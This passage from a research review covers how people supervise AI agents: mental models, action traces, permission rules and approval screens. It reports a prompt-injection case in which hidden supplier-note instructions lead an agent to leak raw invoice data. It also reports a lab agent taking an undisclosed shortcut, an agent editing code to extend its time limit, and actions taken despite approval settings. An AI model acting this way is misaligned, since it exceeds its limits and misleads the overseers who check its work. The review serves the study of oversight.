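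Others overestimated the agents. One participant expected Operator to make slides by itself, but it needed a website such as Google Slides and repeatedly asked the user to "Take Over" and sign in. The participant thought this meant making the slides by hand, and objected, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me." Fourteen of the 31 people ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. When this happened, Operator generally froze without giving an error message, and many users, like the TechRadar editor, thought an idle system was working. One said, "I didn't realize it was failing."

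A few of these beliefs directly affected how users supervised agents. Users who don't know that an agent has stopped have no reason to step in. Manus invited users to send further messages while it was working, but some held back because they feared a new message would derail it. Another participant watched an agent repeat itself without making progress and later regretted not doing more to troubleshoot.

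Trust is harder to connect to supervision. Shome and colleagues use "premature trust" for a fault in the agents, which asked for passwords or made personal choices before users had any reason to trust them. The phrase doesn't mean users trusted too much; several were wary, and one refused to share a Google login. Another wanted to plan a trip by hand first and compare the results, which would be a better check than most described so far in this report.

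The study didn't measure how often participants checked the logs or how many mistakes they caught, so it can't show how much their beliefs changed their supervision. The interviewer also occasionally asked them what they thought was happening, which probably made them more attentive than they would have been at home.

Even experienced users may still be unsure what their agents are doing. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 73.0% of the software practitioners surveyed said they fully understood what their agents did, yet 62.6% had doubted that an agent was taking the actions it claimed. Almost half of the practitioners interviewed for the same study said they understood their agents only partly or not at all. Some were unsure how tools like Claude Code decide when to ask for permission, and one had approved an action that did something other than what they expected.

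*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) comes closer to linking users' expectations to their interventions. Its participants supervised an agent on web pages with "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll down a page. This caution helped them avoid the dark patterns in 14 of 16 tasks. But they also concentrated on the agent's path and paid less attention to the rest of the page, and thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent made its choices. One assumed that it had picked the cheapest product, a belief that would give a user little reason to compare prices.

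### A writing assistant explained in two ways

Designers often assume that people who understand a system will be better at catching its mistakes. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 48 people writing a cover letter with an AI assistant. They distinguish between a functional mental model, which covers how to use a system, and a structural one, which also covers how it works. Someone with a functional model of this assistant knows that pressing Tab brings up suggestions. Someone with a structural model also knows that a language model produces likely continuations of the text and that software filters them before they appear.

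To create the two models, the researchers recruited people who knew little about writing assistants and randomly assigned 24 to each of two videos. The functional video lasted about four minutes. The structural video contained the same material plus an explanation of how the assistant worked, and lasted almost nine. In a quiz afterwards, the structural group did significantly better on the three questions about how the assistant worked.

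Participants then had 15 minutes to write the letter, with five more if needed. Each press of the Tab key brought up as many as five suggestions, and the researchers had set the assistant to put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five. To measure oversight, they logged how often people requested, accepted and edited suggestions, how many instructions people gave, and how much of the letter people wrote themselves. They also used the program Grammarly to count the errors left in each finished letter, and checked how many flawed suggestions people had accepted.

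The logs showed no significant difference in how the two groups used the assistant. But the structural group's letters contained more errors for their length, with the group averages about two-thirds of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's *d* = 0.67). An exploratory analysis found that this group had also accepted more flawed suggestions per word. Raters saw no significant difference in the letters' relevance, flow or tone.

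Better understanding therefore did not lead to better checking, and may have made it worse. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation made the assistant seem more competent, so people relied on it more. The structural group rated the assistant as easier to use (*d* = 0.60), but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of ratings tested.

There are several reasons to doubt that the harm is real. A pilot with eight people found the opposite result, with errors in 22% of the suggestions that the functional group accepted and 11% of those that the structural group accepted. In the main experiment, 16 of the 24 people in the functional group were native English speakers, compared with 10 of the 24 in the structural group, which matters because the task was to spot bad grammar. Native language had no significant effect on accepting flawed suggestions, but 48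 people are too few to rule out an effect. The longer video may also have tired people. The small sample also weakens the finding that the groups used the assistant alike, because an experiment with 24 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations or larger.

The content of the explanation probably matters too. Knowing that software filters the suggestions doesn't help anyone notice that a verb disagrees with its subject. The Asiana trainee, by contrast, didn't know when the autothrottle stops controlling speed, and knowing would have given him a reason to check the airspeed. Rismani and colleagues themselves cite research in which drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding it when it behaved unsafely than drivers who knew only how to operate it.

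The experiment also says little about perceived autonomy. The assistant did nothing until someone pressed a key, and both groups knew that.

### Telling people that an AI is autonomous or sentient

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) changed what people believed about an AI's autonomy. In four preregistered experiments, 2,702 US adults read about Corion, a fictional office assistant that does calculations and looks up information.

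In the first experiment (254 people), one group read that Corion acted independently and could turn itself on at any time. In an example, Corion turned itself on when a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, then decided to read about wind instead of doing maths. The other group read that Corion could do none of this. The second experiment (256 people) instead described Corion either as having senses, moods and emotions or as having none. Participants then rated Corion's abilities and answered questions about AI in general. The effect sizes were:

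| What participants rated | Corion described as autonomous | Corion described as sentient |
|---|---|---|
| Corion's autonomy | 3.20 | 1.64 |
| Corion's sentience | 1.30 | 2.91 |
| Whether people should treat AIs well | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Whether fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Whether AI is harmful | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Support for banning advanced AI | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 |

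People who read that Corion was autonomous rated its autonomy at 75 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 12 in the other group. The descriptions had much smaller effects on moral concern and perceived threat.

The third and fourth experiments (741 and 1,451 people) tested all four combinations of autonomy and sentience. Autonomy again made AI seem more harmful, though in the larger experiment it explained only about 0.3% of the variation in people's answers. Sentience no longer affected perceived harm. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people who read only about sentience may assume the AI is also autonomous and see it as more harmful for that reason.

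The second experiment supports the first part of this explanation. Reading that Corion had feelings raised ratings of its autonomy by about 37 points on a 100-point scale. A companion app that talks about its moods might therefore lead users to overestimate how much it does by itself.

But the study measured attitudes rather than monitoring behaviour, since participants had no work by Corion to check and no action to stop. Someone who finds AI threatening might watch an agent closely, refuse to use one, or approve everything despite the worry. The questions about harm also concerned AI in general, including its effects on future generations. And "autonomy" in the study included choosing one's own goals, which takes much more independence than a coding agent needs to delete a file without asking.

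### The experiment that is still needed

To test whether beliefs about an agent's autonomy affect oversight, researchers would have to tell people different things about how independently it acts, keep its behaviour the same, and measure how people check it. We know of no such experiment on AI agents, though one may exist. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) notes that earlier work on agent design addressed users' mental models and expectations less directly than other parts of the user experience, which may partly explain the lack of experiments.

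*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) studied trust and privacy concerns by varying the real autonomy of an agent that wrote messages for participants. Some participants had to approve every message, others had to approve only those that might reveal sensitive information, and a third group could only watch, with no way to intervene.

Other researchers changed only what they told people. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on a writing assistant after reading a description of its supposed values. A description can therefore change behaviour, although this one was not about what the AI would do unasked. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) found that an instruction had a weaker effect. Participants told to rely on an assistant as much as possible delegated only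 modestly more, on average, than those given no such instruction, and some still hardly used it. The paper attributes this to reliance being a fairly stable personal tendency, which an instruction can change slightly but not override.

The experiment that gave one Cadillac system two names remains the closest match for perceived autonomy, but it didn't report where the drivers were looking. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) provides a better starting point for designing a study that measures checking. It examined whether people put in less effort when they share a job with a robot. Participants searched circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had inspected the boards.

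Researchers could give two groups different beliefs about an AI agent without lying. Suppose both groups supervise the same agent doing the same office task, but a setting makes the agent ask before deleting anything for only one group. The researchers tell each group the truth about its setting but choose a task that involves no deletions, so both groups see identical behaviour. They also plant a few mistakes unrelated to deletion, such as an email to the wrong customer. If the group with the approval rule opens the log less often and misses more of these mistakes, the difference comes from what its members believed about the agent.

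Before the task starts, the researchers would need to ask participants about the agent's autonomy and its competence separately, because a participant might take the approval rule as a sign that the agent is careful, or that it is unreliable. They would also need to count how often people interrupted correct work. The experiment would have to be much bigger than the one with the writing assistant. It would need roughly 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which is about the size of the effect of autonomy on perceived harm.

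### What makes people check better

There is more evidence on whether feedback and experience help people check an agent's work, whatever they believe about its autonomy. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people reviewed a coding agent's work in two rounds of three tasks. In one task per round, the code had a hidden fault but passed the checks supplied with it. After the first round, participants saw how well their solutions had worked. They fixed 27.8% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51.4% in the second.

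Participants did some extra checking in about 92% of these tasks in both rounds. In the second round, their checks were more likely to expose the fault (57.1% compared with 41.7%), and participants were better at recognising it when they saw it. Average confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5, and people who had missed a fault were still nearly as confident as those who had fixed one. Their confidence matched their performance better in the second round, mainly because their performance had improved. The study had no group that did both rounds without feedback, so ordinary practice may account for some of the gain. One participant also began to suspect "a trap in the questions", and that reason for checking harder may not carry over from the laboratory to an office.

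Skill at the underlying work seemed to matter more than experience with agents. Python beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did.

Seeing an agent fail may help users fix its later faults only briefly. Each round also included a task in which the agent's code visibly failed the checks. When a hidden fault came in the next task, participants fixed it 50% of the time (12 of 24). When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed it 9% of the time (1 of 11). But the second figure comes from only six people, and overall, participants fixed hidden faults about as often before seeing a visible failure (39%) as afterwards (40%).

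*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) found that drivers' vigilance faded in a similar way in a simulator. Drivers watched the automation more as soon as it began to fail and less as soon as the failure ended. Their trust fell, then recovered completely. Relaxing again was not necessarily a mistake, because the simulated car was at Level 3, where drivers may look away, and a driver who already expected rare failures learns little from seeing one.

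People who use a reliable system for a long time see no evidence that would correct their mistaken beliefs about it. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, people drove repeatedly with reliable automation, and their trust rose in small steps before levelling off. At the end of the last drive, the automation failed. About 86% of the drivers intervened only after they had passed a speed limit sign and were speeding, and two hit an obstacle.

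Warnings may change what people think without changing what they do. A user who becomes more sceptical of an agent may still not open its log. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which reviews experiments on AI errors, separates scepticism, verification and reliance because a study may measure one and not the others.

Another approach is to slow people down when they trust an AI too much. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested this with AI recommendations. Forced pauses at moments of high trust reduced over-reliance and made people's final decisions more accurate. When trust was low, a ten-second message saying that the AI was "thinking" did not make people more willing to accept good advice. Explanations worked better when they argued for the AI's answer at low trust and against it at high trust. A coding agent could use the same method only if it could estimate its user's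 trust at each step.

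## Interfaces that show users what an agent did and what it may do

An action trace is the record an agent shows its user of the steps it took. A good trace could correct a mistaken belief about what the agent did. Permission settings and approval screens could correct mistaken beliefs before the agent acts.

### What an action trace looks like

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. Its trace starts with the task and the plan, then describes each action in text and summarises each group of actions. A second panel shows the live browser and a series of screenshots. Clicking an icon beside an action opens its screenshot.

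In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to add a pizza to a restaurant order, five of ten attempts to list a recipe site's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

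In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. At the Seattle Children's Museum, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in the state. The museum's website lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's required the agent to tick a box for resident prices, so it seems to have taken the easier route in both cases. Users who thought the agent was only looking up prices underestimated how much it was deciding.

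Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, and many wanted to do something else while the agent worked. One said that after missing part of a trace, "it's hard for me to go back." Most of a trace may also be irrelevant to checking the answer. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 web-agent runs, averaging about 12 steps each, and found that only a quarter of the steps helped to verify the result. The rest were mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

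### Three ways to shorten the trace

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the sequence of actions, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The specification also took longest, at nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of these differences.

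People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show sensible steps without showing that the agent did each one correctly.

The interface for the third study therefore combined the specification with the full trace. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark marked it as unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to highlighted evidence in the text and screenshots. The researchers wrote these annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had wrongly claimed to meet it.

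Twelve new participants judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They used the original trace for four and the new interface for the other four, with about five minutes for each.

| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
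| Confidence when they accepted a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgments out of 48. Going by the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The new interface's only advantage was that nobody using it rejected a right answer, which happened twice with the original trace.

### Why confidence without accuracy is a problem

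Users who feel unsure can check the agent's answer again or do the task themselves. With the original trace, participants were about 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one, so their doubts gave them some idea of which answers to recheck. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both cases, so a user who relied on confidence to decide what to recheck would skip rechecks worth making.

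*Looks Fine to Me* distinguishes perceived oversight (how well people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found and dealt with the fault). The new interface raised perceived oversight without making people better at catching errors.

These results are uncertain because the study was small. The effect on confidence after a missed error could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large (Hedges' *g* = 0.85, 95% interval 0.01 to 1.88), and the time saved on errors that people caught could have been zero. Participants could also use the browser to redo a task, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces, though several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

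Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. Participants also tended to check items with clear answers, such as arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. One participant trusted that the agent had searched thoroughly but added, "I can't really check that." A trace can list the pages an agent opened, but a better source may be on a page it never opened.

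Zhang and colleagues built a tool that makes the evidence easier to use by picking out the pages an agent relied on and reopening them with the same filters and search terms. The 14 people who tested it worked faster and with less effort on the tasks they completed correctly, but this comparison leaves out the errors they missed. The tool found 86% of the relevant pages, so it may miss the page that would expose an error.

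*From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared a chat record with a diagram of the agent's workflow. In one task, the agent read the existing reviews in a spreadsheet but did not use them to filter out old ones before adding more. Two of the six people with the diagram found the error, and nobody with the chat record did. Even a clear display helps only if users read it, and *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking agents' work instead of reviewing it in full.

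### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

Reviewing a trace afterwards may be too late if the agent has already bought something or agreed to share personal data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 22 people each did eight tasks alone on manipulative web pages and supervised the agent Operator on eight others. They supervised it by watching recordings, which they could pause, and skipped a task if they disagreed with what Operator was doing.

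Supervisors often avoided more manipulation than people working alone. For example, 80% avoided a harmful preselected setting, compared with 33% of people working alone. The researchers count improvements in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show that supervisors did better in 10, worse in 2 and the same in 4, where everyone avoided the manipulation in both conditions. Only about 11 people did each task under each condition.

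Operator accounts for some of the avoided manipulations. When the researchers ran it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. In those five tasks, where the person's judgment mattered most, between 25% and 82% of supervisors avoided the manipulation, depending on the task. Skipping a task also counted as avoiding the manipulation. Participants lost nothing by skipping, whereas at home they would still have needed the product.

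The researchers call supervisors' narrow focus on the agent's path attentional tunnelling. Unlike complacent operators, these supervisors missed things while watching the automation closely. Several participants looked only at the product Operator had selected. One said, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted Operator's choice of bin bags but later looked at the page again and thought they might be too small. Participants reported noticing no manipulation 66% of the time when supervising and 59% of the time when working alone.

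The split screen added to participants' mental workload. One panel showed Operator's plan in text and the other showed its actions, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions as the page changed. Guessing at Operator's reasons also took effort. Several participants wanted the agent to stop and let them choose, and one suggested that it offer its top three options.

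### Rules that users write in advance

Users could instead decide what an agent may do before it starts. This might correct a wrong belief about granted autonomy, since someone who has just banned deletions knows the agent isn't allowed to delete anything. Yan tested the idea in the August 2026 experiment with a simulated assistant. Of the 113 participants, 34 decided whether to approve every action, and 44 decided only on those that an automated reviewer passed on to them. The other 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

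| | Approving every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Rules gave the weakest protection. They differed significantly from approving every action, but not from automated review after correction for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time over the 18 actions, although the time spent writing them would matter less over a longer period.

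Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. The assistant asked 56 times to do something the participant had earlier said it should never do, and the participant agreed 24 times.

People with rules were also more permissive than those who judged each action. Nineteen of the 35 with rules let the assistant read private messages (17 when asked and two through an "allow" rule), compared with 12 of the 34 in the other group. Writing a rule may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't ask for their reasons.

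Rules written in plain language also work only if software correctly identifies what each tool does. In a separate simulation without participants, a language model sorted tools into categories of action, and "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered. A user who relied on a rule that missed a tool would underestimate what the agent could do.

### Approval screens that describe consequences

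An agent's request for approval can look harmless if the problem lies in an earlier step. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. A user who correctly believes that the agent waits for permission may still approve the request without realizing that the file contains raw invoice rows.

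The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 people per screen. Each person made twelve decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
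| The exact action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the consequence screen displayed "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" just above the decision buttons. It also quoted the user's original limit but left the user to decide whether the action broke it.

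Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same facts around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People may find it easier to refuse an outcome they understand, which would fit with Claude Code users rejecting plans far more often than permission prompts.

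Confidence matched accuracy better with the consequence screen than with the log, unlike in the trace study. This may be because the consequence screen used recorded events instead of the agent's own account and gave no verdict like a green tick. However, the studies differed in many other ways, and Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people notice when the consequence statement is wrong.

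The drawbacks would be more noticeable if unsafe requests were rare. If 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment, switching from the short description to the consequence screen would stop about three more unsafe actions. Users would also refuse about 58 more harmless requests and take nearly five more hours in total. That could be a good tradeoff for bank transfers but a poor one for calendar entries.

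In a simulation without people, Hossain and colleagues let the monitoring software behind the screen block actions itself. Unauthorised actions then went through in 6 of 120 malicious runs for one agent, down from 52, and in 7 of 120 for another, down from 58. Each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. In a separate test, the monitor missed 13 of 120 violations, so a screen that relied on it would sometimes fail to warn the user.

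### What "needs approval" means in commercial agents

Permission settings can themselves create false beliefs. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research proposals and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, but they did not test any of the designs on users.

Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking even though "Needs approval" was selected. A technical record in the browser showed that the system had marked the action as not requiring approval. Users who took the label literally would underestimate the agent's autonomy, and they could turn off this automatic approval only by blocking the tool.

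Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork to withdraw an agent's access to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but reopening an old session restored it. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail without approval, although the ordinary chat mode required it. OpenAI's Codex was clearer. It had a setting for automated review, which was off by default, but users could not turn it on for only some tools.

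More accurate labels would correct some of these beliefs with little burden on users, but would not reduce the number of prompts. The commercial agents mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. Twelve of the research proposals tried to reduce the work of setting permissions, including five that predicted the user's wishes from context. Such predictions save effort, but users may not know which limits apply. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

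### Auditing, watching and steering in a biology laboratory

Users can look for misjudgments before, during or after an agent's work. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes all three kinds of oversight. Passi and Singh did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks.

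One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed the team's numerical check. The team discovered the shortcut only when they audited how the agent had reached its answer. Even when a result looks right, users can learn from such an audit that the agent chose more of the method than they had assumed.

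Auditing can take a lot of reading, though. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words.

A user watching an agent live could see that it has stopped or gone off course while there is still time to step in. Watching live would have corrected the Operator users who thought a frozen agent was working. But the person watching needs to know what to look for. In another laboratory task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, plotted the movements of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks, so if they didn't, something had already gone wrong.

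The plot could still look right when the labels were wrong. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent moving data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The team did not watch its agents continuously, so this example suggests what a useful live display might contain but does not show that live monitoring works.

Steering means setting limits and giving guidance before the agent starts. The team debated whether to give agents only the goal, the data and the desired output, or to add intermediate steps and helper code. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into what was meant to be a test. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the detailed prompt cost more to run.

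Writing instructions can show users what they have assumed the agent will know or ask about. A researcher who writes "average each fly first" has realised that the agent might do something else. One who leaves it out may have handed over that decision without noticing. But users can't tell from their instructions whether the agent will follow them. When the company Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, an agent for automating research, some experiments exceeded the time limit. The agent tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.
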